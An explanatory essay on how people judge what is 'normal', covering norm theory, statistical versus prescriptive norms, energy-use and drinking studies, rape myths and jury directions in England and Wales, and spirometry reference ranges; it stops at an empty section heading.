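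Ideals enter this theory because they come to mind easily. Kahneman and Miller suggest that people imagining a different outcome find it easier to change something for the better than for the worse. They asked 92 people about two tennis players who had both lost on a tie-break, Tom because his opponent served an ace and Jim because of his own unforced error. Most (85%) expected Jim to spend more time thinking about the match that night. To imagine winning, Jim only has to imagine himself playing better, while Tom has to imagine his opponent playing worse.

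People may instead have reached the television answers by judging what is normal from the examples that came to mind. If ideal examples come to mind more often than their numbers justify, the result will lie between the average and the ideal, even if people don't store a mixed idea of the normal. Bear and Knobe think people probably do store one, because people talk about what is normal so often and can learn it directly from hearing others call something weird. They concede that their experiments can't rule out people working it out afresh each time.

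Kahneman and Miller distinguish normality from probability. For a man, being 5 feet 10 inches tall to the nearest inch is more probable than being 175 centimeters tall to the nearest centimeter, because an inch covers a wider range, but it is no more normal. Similarly, it can be more surprising to hear that the favorite lost the first set of a tennis match than to hear that the favorite lost the first set and went on to win. Some people who break the conjunction rule may be judging how surprising each statement would be instead of how probable it is.

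Their theory is mainly about how people react after an event, whereas a prescriptive template is supposed to explain how people predict one. The difference matters when someone judges a report of what another person did. A listener who can easily picture a better response may find the actual one abnormal, and perhaps harder to believe, without estimating how often people behave that way.

### When children treat the typical as required

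People also infer what is proper from what is common. Schools, for example, once forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hand. Young children make this inference readily. Bear and Knobe describe a study by Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho in which children learned that the members of a group always eat orange berries. The children concluded that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind. Adults did this much less, if at all.

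In other experiments, children protested when someone played a new game differently from the way they had learned it. The adult who taught them had said things like "This is how daxing goes", which the children might have taken as a rule. But in a 2011 study by Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello, children objected to deviations after only watching an adult do something confidently. Bear and Knobe suggest that young children find it harder than adults to separate what is common from what is right, and so rely more on an idea of the normal that includes both.

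Another explanation is that people look for a purpose behind whatever is common. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How “is” shapes “ought” for folk-biological concepts*, tested this in four studies with 591 people. Someone who knows that most zebras have stripes may suppose that stripes help zebras hide from predators. If so, a zebra without them is worse off, and in that sense zebras should have stripes. Manipulating people's beliefs about a feature's function affected both how typical they found the feature and whether they thought animals ought to have it.

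This explains why some common features seem required and others don't. According to earlier research that Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo cite, people think dogs should bark, and that something is probably wrong with a dog that doesn't. They don't think the same of a dog without a collar. The "should" need not be moral. A zebra should have stripes in the sense that it is at a disadvantage without them.

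The same beliefs about function can also lead people to infer what is common from what is ideal. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo describe how people who learned that a longer snout helps an animal get food then judged long-snouted animals more typical of the species. However, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, in *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?*, studied 669 people from age five to adulthood and found that ideas of which animals best represent a category change with age, so the tendency isn't fixed.

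The newest study is evidence against the idea that children confuse how things are with how they should be. Foster-Hanson, Ziska and Rhodes (2025), in *How Cultural Input Shapes The Development Of Idealized Biological Prototypes*, found that American children expected features that serve an animal well to be more frequent than others. But the children didn't explicitly disapprove of animals that lacked those features. They seem to have made a factual mistake, assuming that nearly all members of a category share its ideal features. The study was about animals, so it doesn't show that children would be as tolerant of people who behave differently from their group, for example by eating different berries.

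In a short lesson, children aged seven and eight heard a teacher correct a general statement about what a kind of animal is like and point out that different features serve different functions. Foster-Hanson and colleagues found that the children then regarded animals closer to the average as the best representatives of their kind. If adults also overestimate how common good behavior is because they assume that most people are alike, they too might benefit from learning how much people vary, though none of these researchers tested that.

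### The average as a scientific habit

Perhaps it is surprising, then, that anyone uses a plain average as a standard. In *The Average Isn’t Normal*, Knobe and Henry Cowles, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, argue that doing so is a scientific practice that took hold in the nineteenth century and departs from how people ordinarily think.

They use television to explain the practice. Suppose four people watched 4, 0.5, 2.5 and 7 hours yesterday. The mean is 3.5 hours, so a statistician might rewrite the figures as 0.5, −3, −1 and 3.5, their distances from the mean. This procedure does not depend on how much television is good for people. By contrast, someone who says that four hours is "more than normal" may be comparing it with a lower figure that is partly an ideal.

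Around 1800, scientists who called something "normal" still often implied approval. For a doctor, the normal state of the body was the healthy one. Mathematicians had developed what became known as the normal curve to describe measurement errors, but later writers applied it to people. In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet looked for laws of human behavior, including crime, but applied them only to an "average man" and so avoided seeming to deny individual free will. By 1897 the French sociologist Émile Durkheim could write of a normal rate of suicide without implying that suicide was good.

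The statistical sense of "normal" was never completely separated from value judgments. The British scientist Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, helped make the average a routine tool but regarded average intelligence as something to improve on. In 1920 the statistician Karl Pearson regretted the name "normal curve" because it led people to think that all other distributions were abnormal.

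Cowles and Knobe mention several possible reasons for the change but don't claim to know why it happened. The possibilities include the political authority of numbers, calculating machines, and journals that expected results others could check. Scientists with different values can also agree on a mean more easily than on an ideal.

The historical evidence is about scientists, so it can't show how ordinary people thought before 1800. For that, Cowles and Knobe rely largely on modern experiments, including the television study with its weaknesses. That study is also a reason to keep their claim narrow. When Bear and Knobe asked for the average amount of television, people said four hours, even though others put the ideal at about two. People without scientific training can evidently judge what is average separately from what is ideal. But using the average as the standard of comparison when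 asked what is normal may be unusual.

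## Who counts as "normal people"

People also use "normal" to describe one another, and listeners can easily take the word to mean "like most people". Benjamin Ross Hoffman objected to this in a blog post, *Normies vs Statistical Normality* (2021). Lulie Tanett had written on Twitter that anyone who is "alienating or unable to relate to normal people" is "doing intellectualism wrong". When Hoffman asked what she meant by normal, Tanett answered that normal people have a steady job and nothing that looks like a mental illness, and that nowadays they are typically working class.

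Hoffman replied that 1 in 5 Americans have a diagnosable mental illness and 2 in 5 are not in the labor force, so the people Tanett described may not be most people. On Hoffman's account, "normies" (slang for conventional people) try to match a shared picture of normal life. By calling that picture normal, they make it sound as if most people match it. Anyone who doesn't then seems to be one of a few odd people facing a large, united public, so being different looks rarer and riskier than it is.

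This would be mistaking a prescriptive norm for a statistical one. If Bear and Knobe are right that people's idea of the normal mixes what is common with what is ideal, a speaker could make this mistake without noticing.

### How many people meet both conditions

Suppose that 80% of people have no mental illness and 60% have a job. The share who meet both conditions can't be more than 60%, because only 60% have a job. It is smallest if the 20% with a mental illness and the 40% without a job are entirely different people. Then 60% of the population fails one condition or the other, and 40% meets both. If the conditions are unrelated, the share is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. In general,

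P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

Most people can have a job and most can be free of mental illness, even if fewer than half meet both conditions. By the conjunction rule, adding a condition can only lower the share or leave it unchanged. If 70% of people meet each of three unrelated conditions, about 34% meet all three.

Hoffman's two figures are still about right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *The Employment Situation* that 38% of Americans aged 16 or over covered by its survey (105.0 million of 275.7 million) were outside the labor force in October 2026. But the labor force includes unemployed people looking for work, and Tanett's condition was a steady job. Only 59.3% had a job of any kind. The US government's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, or SAMHSA (2026), estimates that 20.6% of adults had a mental illness in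 2025. These figures imply that between 39% and 59% of people have a job and no mental illness, or 47% if the two are unrelated.

They do seem to be nearly unrelated. In older figures from SAMHSA, for 2018, about 61% of adults with a mental illness had a full-time or part-time job, close to the share of the whole population with one. Mental illness can make it harder to keep a job, but it is also less common among older people, many of whom have retired, and perhaps these effects roughly cancel out. Combining the three sets of figures gives a rough picture of the population:

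| | Has a job | Has no job |
|---|---|---|
| No mental illness | 47% | 33% |
| Mental illness | 13% | 8% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They are approximate, since the figures come from different years and the two surveys start at different ages.)

### The commenters' objections

One reader objected that by Hoffman's own numbers the excluded people are not a majority. Each of the two groups is a minority, but together they could make up 40% to 60% of the population, so Hoffman's figures neither prove nor rule out that most people are excluded. The best estimate from the newer data is 53%.

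Another reader had two better objections. Tanett would surely have counted someone retired from a steady job as normal, which the reader guessed would cut the share excluded by the first condition from 40% to about 20%. She also probably used "looks like a mental illness" to mean something an ordinary person would recognize as one, and the reader estimated that this applies to about 10% of people.

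The second point matters because official estimates of mental illness depend a good deal on the definition. SAMHSA's narrower category of serious mental illness covers only 6.9% of adults. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, clinicians interviewed a sample of the people surveyed, and statisticians used the interviews to build a model that predicts mental illness from everyone's survey answers, so the estimates are not counts of diagnoses. The agency has just replaced its old model with one based on newer diagnostic criteria. Using the old model, SAMHSA (2025) reported that 23.4% of adults had a mental illness in 2024 and 5.6% had a serious one. Much of the difference from the 2025 figures may come from the new model.

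The answer to Hoffman's question changes with these choices:

| Who meets the job condition | Who fails the health condition | Share meeting both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| People with a job (59.3%) | Any mental illness (20.6%) | 47% |
| People with a job (59.3%) | Serious mental illness (6.9%) | 55% |
| Workers and retired workers (a guess of 80%) | Any mental illness (20.6%) | 64% |
| Workers and retired workers (a guess of 80%) | Recognizable mental illness (a guess of 10%) | 72% |

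Normal people are probably a majority on the most natural reading of what Tanett said. Hoffman's claim that most people are excluded holds only if retired people count as abnormal and the definition of mental illness is broad. As one commenter noticed, Hoffman and Tanett may have had different people in mind. Hoffman describes normies as suburban professionals, while Tanett's normal people are typically working class.

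Still, calling a kind of person normal doesn't show that most people are like that, and a description that combines several common features can fit far fewer people than any one of those features does. Even on the most generous reading in the table, more than a quarter of people don't fit.

Hoffman also concludes that being deviant by normie standards can bring a person closer to the statistical average and help them relate to more people. This is much less convincing. A retired teacher, a student and an office worker with an anxiety disorder each fail one of the two conditions, having a job and having no mental illness, but they have little else in common. Someone who also fails a condition won't necessarily resemble them. People who meet both conditions are still the largest of the four groups. Tanett's advice doesn't depend on normies being a majority, since an intellectual who can't talk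 to 47% of the population has a problem.

Hoffman's account of why people conform is opinion, offered without evidence. Hoffman describes normies as people who feel safe when they resemble the shared idea of normality and scared when they don't, so they keep adjusting their behavior to match it. In this account, they also gang up on people who don't conform. But most people have other reasons to want a steady job and good health, and Hoffman acknowledges that people with similar beliefs and preferences will often act alike without any pressure to conform.

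### Ten measurements of 4,063 airmen

A description with many conditions may fit nobody. Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, showed this with body measurements because he wanted engineers to stop designing for the average man. A doorway as high as the average man, for instance, would force about half of men to stoop.

For *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Daniels took the records of 4,063 flying personnel and chose ten measurements that matter for clothing. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which usually covers the middle 25% to 30% of men. For height, the range was about 174 to 178 centimeters. Daniels then went through the measurements one at a time, keeping only the men who had been average on all of them so far. The last column below gives the number who would have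 been left if the measurements were unrelated, calculated from his count of average men on each one:

| Measurement | Men left | Men left if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
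| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

The measurements are related, since a man of average height is more likely than other men to have arms of average length. This greatly slowed the decline in the number of men remaining, but ten measurements were still enough to eliminate everyone. Daniels also checked one of the last two men on 100 other measurements, and only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

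The result depends on how narrowly "average" is defined, and Daniels admitted that any definition is arbitrary. If each range had covered the middle 90% of men, about 35% would have passed all ten tests even if the measurements were unrelated (0.9¹⁰), and more if they were related. The conditions in Tanett's description are similarly broad, so there would still be people who meet them all. The result is a better warning about detailed ideas of a normal person, such as someone with the usual sort of family, income, health, tastes and opinions. All 4,063 men were flying personnel, so falling outside the average range on a measurement didn't mean that anything was wrong with them.

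### Telling households what their neighbors use

Hoffman assumes that people adjust their behavior to what they think is normal. Experimental evidence suggests that some do, whatever their motives. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues tested this with household electricity use. They distinguished descriptive norms (what people think others commonly do) from injunctive norms (what people think others approve of). These are beliefs about statistical and prescriptive norms, respectively.

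The researchers read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and then left messages on the doors. Each message gave the household's own daily use, the neighborhood average and some tips for saving energy. For half of the households, chosen at random, the researcher added a hand-drawn face, happy if the household had used less than average and sad if it had used more. A second message followed a week later, and the final meter reading came three weeks after that. Average daily use changed as follows, in kilowatt-hours:

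| Household and message | First week | Next three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| High users, average only | −1.22 | −1.03 (not significant) |
| High users, average and sad face | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| Low users, average only | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Low users, average and happy face | +0.24 (not significant) | +0.10 (not significant) |

High users cut back, as the researchers had hoped. But low users who learned only the average increased their use by about 9% in the first week. They had apparently taken the average as a standard, although nobody had told them they should use that much. Low users whose message also had a happy face kept using about the same amount as before.

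But every household received a message, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. Some households probably had low readings at first because the family was away or the weather was mild, and their use would have gone up again anyway. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) describes two follow-up studies that used control groups to check for this, one on how much fruit students ate and the other on how many unhealthy snacks. Messages about the average had no effect in either study compared with no message.

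Regression to the mean can't explain why low users did better with a happy face than without one, because the faces were assigned at random and regression should have raised use equally in both groups. But the evidence for this difference, and so for the claim that approval prevents the increase, is fairly weak. A rough test based on the published figures gives p ≈ .15 for the first week and p ≈ .04 for the next three weeks.

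Much larger trials followed when a company called Opower began mailing households reports that compared their electricity use with that of 100 neighbors who had homes of similar size and the same type of heating (J-PAL, *Opower*). Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analyzed trials with 600,000 households, including a control group that received no reports. On average, the reports reduced electricity use by 2.0%. The tenth of households that had used the most cut back by 6.3%, and the tenth that had used the least by 0.3%.

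So the lightest users didn't increase their use on average, although the San Marcos results suggested they might. Opower's reports also carried signs of approval, which could be the reason. Allcott tested this by comparing households just above and just below the cutoffs between categories of approval. These households are almost the same except for the approval they receive, so any gap in their later use should be due to it. Approval played no significant role in keeping low users from using more.

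These trials are good evidence that people change their behavior a little when they learn what others do. They give little support to the idea that showing careful people only the average makes them careless, but they don't refute it, because no household received the average without the approval.

The response also depends on who the others are. Looking back at the 2007 study, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) describe Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn's reanalysis of Opower's data. Energy use rose after the reports arrived among politically conservative households that used more than their neighbors, gave nothing to environmental groups and didn't pay for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues suggest that these people associated saving energy with a group they wanted to distance themselves from. If so, telling someone what normal people do may have little effect, or backfire, when that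 person doesn't want to be like them.

### Misjudging what others approve of

The households received accurate figures, but in ordinary life people have to guess what others do and think, and they can all guess wrong in the same direction. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who had earlier worked on norm theory with Kahneman, published a study of attitudes to drinking on campus. Students said they were less comfortable with drinking than the average student was, and less comfortable than their own friends. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with each other.

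Students can't, on average, be less comfortable than the average student. Either they overestimated how comfortable the others were, or they understated their own comfort when researchers asked. Psychologists call the first possibility pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one view but believe most of the others hold a different one. This could easily happen with drinking, because students see each other drink at parties without seeing each other's doubts.

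*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes an earlier study by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz that found a similar gap. Almost two-thirds of the students thought that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose a more permissive statement as their own view, but over 60% chose one as the general attitude on campus.

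Prentice and Miller's work comes closer to supporting Hoffman than the electricity experiments do, because many of these students felt that they differed from a majority that didn't exist. Over a semester, male students' attitudes moved closer to what they wrongly took to be the norm, though female students' attitudes didn't. Students of both sexes who thought their views differed from the average student's also showed signs of alienation from the university. But this didn't require anyone to exaggerate the size of a coalition, and the study doesn't show that students who drank wanted to punish those who didn't.

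If a false belief about others keeps people drinking, correcting it should lead them to drink less. Schroeder and Prentice tested this at Princeton, where 452 first-year students attended a discussion about alcohol early in their first semester. The researchers randomly assigned each group to discuss either the evidence that students misjudge each other's attitudes or how to make responsible decisions. Among the students followed up four to six months later, those who had discussed the misjudgment reported drinking significantly less than those who had discussed responsible decisions. The discussion seems to have worked by weakening the pressure to conform. The study relied on students' own reports of their drinking, and it had no group without a discussion because university officials thought it wrong to leave anyone out.

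Many American colleges have tried the simpler approach of publicizing how much students actually drink. By 2002 nearly half of 746 colleges in one survey had run such a campaign, but Schultz and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with drinking going up in some cases. Some students underestimate how much others drink, so the true figure gives them a reason to drink more. A poster with the message that most students have four or fewer drinks at a party may reassure a student who has two, but a student who has none could conclude that not drinking is abnormal.

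## How jurors expect a rape complainant to behave

Mistaken ideas about how most people behave can also affect a criminal verdict. In a rape case, the complainant (the person who says they were raped) and the defendant are often the only witnesses, and jurors must decide whether to believe the complainant. If they ask what a real victim would have done, they are relying on a script, the sequence of actions they expect in that kind of situation. Few jurors know of enough cases to tell how often victims follow it.

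Legal scholars call the expected pattern "real rape", after a 1987 book by the American law professor Susan Estrich. In this pattern, a stranger attacks without warning, and the victim fights back, is visibly distressed and goes to the police at once. In *Evidence in sexual offences prosecutions* (2025), the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reforms in England and Wales, calls false beliefs that come from such stereotypes "rape myths".

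### The pattern compared with the data

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people about crimes against them, including crimes they didn't report to the police. In a 2021 Office for National Statistics analysis of the survey, about 1 in 7 women who had experienced rape or assault by penetration since the age of 16 said the attacker was a stranger. Partners and former partners were the most common attackers. By the conjunction rule, the share of these women whose experience fit the whole pattern can't be larger than the share attacked by strangers.

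Many victims are unable to fight back. *Structural Validity of the Tonic Immobility Scale* describes tonic immobility as a temporary state in which a person can't move and responds little to what is happening. It resembles the way some animals play dead when they can't escape a predator. In *I did not scream. i could not; i was terrified*, a study of women in Nigeria, one woman recalled trying to fight off her attacker and then suddenly being unable to move or scream.

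The best-known figures come from a 2017 study by Anna Möller, Hans Peter Söndergaard and Lotti Helström of 298 women who had gone to a Stockholm emergency clinic for rape victims within a month of the assault. On a questionnaire, 70% reported significant immobility during the assault and 48% reported extreme immobility. Those who reported immobility were more likely to have post-traumatic stress disorder or severe depression six months later. *Integrating general practitioners into crisis management* cites this link in connection with terrorist attacks and floods.

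The 70% figure may not apply to all victims. Most never go to such a clinic, and those who do may have reacted differently from the rest. The women also described their reactions from memory. But even if the true share were half as large, immobility would be common, and a juror who expected every victim to struggle would often be wrong.

Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman write in *Understanding the emotional victim effect* that a witness's emotional demeanor isn't related to honesty or accuracy, but that people often find distressed complainants more credible than calm ones.

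The Law Commission states that most rapes are never reported and that delay in reporting is common. In the Crime Survey analysis, fewer than 1 in 6 of the women had told the police. But this figure doesn't help jurors judge a late complaint, because they only see reported cases. They would need to know how many genuine complaints come late and how many false ones do.

### What a late complaint proves

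A delay makes a complaint less likely to be true only if false complaints are late more often than true ones. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of true complaints that are late by the share of false complaints that are late. The script supplies at most a guess about the first share. Even if most true complaints are prompt, it doesn't follow that a late one is probably false, or even that the delay counts against it.

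In an example with invented numbers, a juror judges from the other evidence that the odds are 3 to 1 that the complaint is true, a probability of 75%. The juror then learns that the complainant waited a week before going to the police.

| True complaints that are late | False complaints that are late | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the complaint is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 80% |
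| 40% | 40% | 1 | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 16% |

In the first three rows, most true complaints are prompt, so a late one is atypical. Yet the delay makes the complaint more believable in the first row, has no effect in the second and makes it less believable in the third. The juror in the last row believes the script and so thinks that true complaints are almost never late. If the third row's figures are correct, this juror should put the probability that the complaint is true at 60%, but puts it at 16%.

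Nobody has good figures for the second column, because researchers would need a sample of complaints known to be false, and investigators can seldom be certain that a complaint is false. If investigators are more suspicious of late complaints, they will also label more of them false, and their records will then seem to confirm that false complaints tend to be late.

It is hard even to guess whether genuine or invented complaints are more likely to be delayed. Someone with a genuine complaint may hesitate out of shame or fear, while someone inventing one may need time to think of it. But someone inventing a complaint also has a reason to match what people expect, by describing a struggle and reporting promptly.

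### What mock jurors said

English law prohibits jurors from revealing their deliberations, so researchers mostly study volunteers. For *Reacting to Rape* (2009), the British legal scholars Louise Ellison and Vanessa Munro had volunteers watch one of nine short reconstructions of a rape trial and then try to reach a verdict as a group. They examined how the volunteers responded when the complainant had not physically resisted, had delayed reporting the rape, or seemed calm.

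Some juries also heard guidance about how victims behave, either from an expert near the start of the trial or from the judge at the end. *Complainant Credibility & General Expert Witness Testimony in Rape Trials*, a summary of the research, reports that juries responded similarly to both.

Jurors who received the guidance were less likely to regard a three-day delay or a calm manner as necessarily a problem, but it had no detectable effect on how much resistance or injury they expected. Many jurors expected rape to leave physical injuries, including genital ones. The guidance had explained that a victim might freeze, but jurors often didn't connect this with rape by someone the victim knew.

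This last result suggests that some jurors treated freezing as part of the stranger script. They could accept that a woman might freeze when a stranger attacked her in the street, but still expected her to push away a man she knew. In later work, Ellison and Munro cautioned against explaining everything by the "real rape" stereotype, because jurors may accept in principle that an acquaintance can commit rape. Jurors who accept this may still expect the victim to react in a particular way.

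Alternatively, the expectation of resistance may be a prescriptive template. A juror who thinks a woman ought to fight off a man she knows may still expect her to after learning how often women freeze, just as the students who heard about the seizure experiment still expected individuals to help. Ellison and Munro's results fit this idea but don't test it. Jurors may also care about resistance because they are wondering what the defendant knew, a question that guidance about victims' reactions doesn't address.

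Individual volunteers may respond even less to an explanation. In *The effect of expert witness testimony and complainant cognitive statements* (2018), 280 people read a short account of a date rape in which the complainant behaved in a way they might not expect. Different versions included an expert's explanation of the behavior, the complainant's own explanation, both, or neither. The version people read had no significant effect on how likely they thought the defendant was to be guilty, or on how credible they found the complainant. However, a written summary is a weak substitute for a trial, and finding no significant effect doesn't prove that there was none.

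### What real jurors said

The main evidence on the other side comes from Cheryl Thomas, a professor at University College London, who in 2020 published a survey of 771 people who had just finished jury service. According to Irish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths*, the vast majority of them rejected the ideas that rape must leave bruises, that a person will always fight back and that victims will always report a rape immediately. Thomas concluded that earlier claims of widespread juror bias in sexual offense cases were wrong.

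Thomas also argued that mock jurors are a poor substitute for real ones because they volunteer. In a separate survey of 1,175 jurors, 87% said they would have opted out if jury service had been voluntary. This is a reason for caution about mock juries, but it doesn't show that mock jurors hold different beliefs about rape. Some people who would avoid two weeks in court might still agree to spend an afternoon in a study.

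In *Myths about myths?*, Daly, Smith and colleagues (2023) criticized the survey and the conclusions people had drawn from it. They found some of the questions ambiguous and saw signs that many jurors were ambivalent. An unknown number of the jurors had sat on sexual offense trials, and the survey wasn't designed to find out what had influenced a verdict. Daly and colleagues also distinguished between believing a myth in the abstract and applying it to a case.

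The last criticism is the most important. A juror can easily disagree that a victim will *always* fight back, but may still think that most victims would and wonder why this one didn't. Experiments on base rates have repeatedly found that people can know a general fact without using it to judge an individual. Some of the jurors may also have just heard a judge warn against these beliefs, and their answers would then partly reflect the warning.

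The critics' own evidence has weaknesses too. Stuart Waiton, an academic at Abertay University, argues that the questionnaires researchers use to measure belief in rape myths reflect political and ethical views, and that researchers have been one-sided about empathy for victims. His complaint is reasonable if researchers look harder for attitudes that make jurors too ready to acquit than for those that make them too ready to convict.

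The Law Commission weighed this research along with a New Zealand study of real jurors, which found some illegitimate reasoning in their decisions. The Commission concluded that experts disagree about how often myths influence juries, but that the risk is real enough to act on. This conclusion is sensible, since Thomas's survey is good evidence that most jurors don't openly endorse the crudest myths, while the mock juries show that such expectations can come up when people discuss a case. Neither shows how many verdicts would have been different without these expectations. The Commission recommends changing the law so that researchers can study real deliberations.

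### Directions to juries

In England and Wales, the main remedy is a direction, the judge's instruction to jurors on how to approach the evidence. Judges decide whether to give one about rape myths. They usually start from examples in the Crown Court Compendium, a handbook for judges, and adapt them to the case. People who responded to the Law Commission's consultation complained that judges differed in how often they gave such directions and in what they said.

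The Law Commission's final report, published on July 22, 2025, recommends guidance on when judges should give a direction. For example, a judge should give one when a lawyer's question or a piece of evidence relates to a myth, unless no reasonable jury would think it mattered. The report also recommends changes to the example directions. One would list common responses to an attack, including freezing, going limp, trying to befriend the attacker, fighting and fleeing. Another would warn jurors against assuming that there is a typical rapist or victim. A new direction would address the belief that a victim would never stay in contact with the attacker.

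In particularly complex cases, the report recommends allowing experts to explain how people in general respond to sexual violence, but not to comment on whether the complainant is telling the truth. It rejects calls to remove juries from these trials, because there isn't enough evidence that this would help.

The campaign group End Violence Against Women objected, in *Law Commission takes aim at myths and misconceptions* (2025), to leaving directions to the judge's discretion. The government did not take up the question at first. In a December 2025 letter to the Law Commission, *Use of Evidence in Sexual Offence Prosecutions*, the minister for victims, Davies-Jones (2025), promised legislation on what evidence lawyers may use and how complainants testify, but did not mention directions.

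The resulting Courts and Tribunals Bill follows the report only in part. The Law Commission had proposed two tests for admitting evidence about a complainant's sexual history. The evidence would need substantial value as proof of something important in the case, and admitting it must not seriously harm the administration of justice. Under the second test, a judge would have to consider the risk of introducing myths into the trial and the defendant's right to a fair trial. Lewis (2026) pointed out in *Evidence to the House of Commons Public Bill Committee* that the Bill adopted only the first test.

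The government has since gone further than the Law Commission on directions. On December 1, 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *Rape victims protected from victim blaming in the courtroom* (2026) announced plans to make judges warn juries about rape myths, including assumptions about delay, freezing and later contact with the attacker. According to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to be required to address rape myths in sexual offence trials*, the government plans to do this by amending the Bill. The duty, still a proposal in early December 2026, would cover all sexual offense cases unless the judge considers a direction unnecessary.

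The announcement followed criticism of the defense in the trial of the comedian Russell Brand, whose barrister had asked why the complainants did not fight back. The jury convicted Brand of rape and sexual assault. Baroness Levitt, a former justice minister who campaigned for the change, said that the judge's directions in that trial appeared exemplary and that most judges already handle these issues well. The Criminal Bar Association opposes the plan, arguing that judges have been addressing rape myths for decades.

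If both are right about current practice, the new duty would make little difference in most trials, though it might help where a judge would otherwise have said nothing. But the barrister asked about resistance, and in Ellison and Munro's experiment guidance did not change the expectation that a complainant would resist. Requiring a direction won't help much if jurors don't see how it applies to the case, so its wording matters too. A judge could say explicitly, for instance, that people may freeze when the attacker is someone they know.

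### Fairness to defendants

A warning can also go too far. An article in UnHerd (2020) argues that a defense based on delay or inconsistency is sometimes a good one, and that unprejudiced jurors may take a warning about myths as a hint to ignore it. The risk is greatest if the judge tells jurors only about genuine complaints. A juror who hears that many genuine victims delay might conclude that delay is a sign of a genuine complaint. That would repeat the original mistake the other way round, because the juror still doesn't know how often false complaints are late.

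Not every kind of behavior can support a complaint, either. In the first row of the table, learning that the complaint was late raises the probability that it is true from 75% to 80%, so learning that it was prompt must lower that probability. With the same invented numbers, 60% of true complaints and 70% of false ones are prompt, so the odds fall from 3 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. The probability before a juror learns about the timing is an average of the two possible probabilities afterward, weighted by how likely each timing is, so if one is higher than the starting point, the other has to be lower.

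A juror who attributes a complainant's calm to shock but treats tears as proof of sincerity is making an error, whatever the true frequencies of calm and tears are. If demeanor is unrelated to honesty, neither should count as evidence. Judges have long given juries balanced directions on delay, telling them that a late complaint isn't necessarily false and an immediate one isn't necessarily true.

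The Law Commission considered whether expert evidence might create a new standard for how victims should behave. It thought the risk acceptable because experts broadly agree that responses vary, and the evidence is meant to challenge the idea of a typical response. This is persuasive as long as jurors are told that responses vary. They could still treat a list of common reactions as a new checklist, and a complainant who fought back and called the police at once shouldn't seem less credible for it.

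The defense must also be able to argue that a complainant's behavior matters for a reason specific to the case. If a complainant went to the police the day after a bitter argument about money, the defense may reasonably ask the jury to consider the timing. General figures on late complaints are little help in judging a delay that ended in those circumstances.

Lack of resistance can also matter to what the defendant believed. To convict someone of rape in England and Wales, a jury must be sure both that the complainant didn't consent and that the defendant didn't reasonably believe they did. A person who freezes has not consented, but evidence that people freeze doesn't settle what the defendant could reasonably have believed. That depends on all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out whether the complainant consented.

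Another Law Commission proposal, a direction on misconceptions about how common false allegations are, needs particular care. A juror who hears that false allegations are rare could treat this as a base rate and start the trial thinking that the defendant is probably guilty. People should start from the base rate in most of the problems in this field, but the presumption of innocence forbids it in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case with evidence about this defendant.

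## Normal lung function

Unlike jurors, who rarely have figures on how most victims behave, doctors have plenty of figures on how most bodies work. These can still mislead people who assume that what is common in a group is healthy for it. For decades this happened with spirometry, a test of how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Laboratories expected less air from Black patients than from white patients of the same age, sex and height, so they reported some results as normal for Black patients that they would have called impaired in white patients.

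### How medicine sets a normal range

To set a normal range, also called a reference range, researchers measure a group of people who seem healthy and mark off the extreme results. For blood tests, the range usually covers the middle 95% of the group, so by definition 5% of healthy people have abnormal results, half too high and half too low. In spirometry, doctors are mostly concerned with low results, so the limit is often the 5th percentile, and 5% of healthy people fall below it.

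If the results follow a normal curve, the 5th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. In a group with a mean of 4.0 liters and a standard deviation of 0.5 liters,

lower limit = 4.0 − 1.645 × 0.5 ≈ 3.2 liters

If a test flags 5% of healthy people, a healthy person has a 95% chance of a normal result. With 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance that all are normal is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so 64% of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. Real tests are often related, which tends to lower this figure, but a doctor who orders enough of them will still find something abnormal in many healthy patients. For the same reason, Daniels found no airman who was average on every measurement. An abnormal result is therefore not a diagnosis, and as with any positive test, its meaning depends partly on how common the disease is.

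The method puts 5% of the reference group below the limit however healthy the group is. Suppose that polluted air reduced the lung function of everyone in the example by a tenth. The mean would fall to 3.6 liters and the limit to about 2.9, and 5% of the group would still be below it. Researchers who compared the members only with each other would not notice the loss.

Researchers try to prevent this by leaving out people whose lungs are likely to be damaged. The most widely used standards come from an international project, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), which based them on 74,187 people who reported no smoking and no respiratory symptoms. But these criteria don't exclude people who grew up in poverty, breathed bad air or worked with dust, as long as they had no symptoms.

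### Expecting less from Black patients

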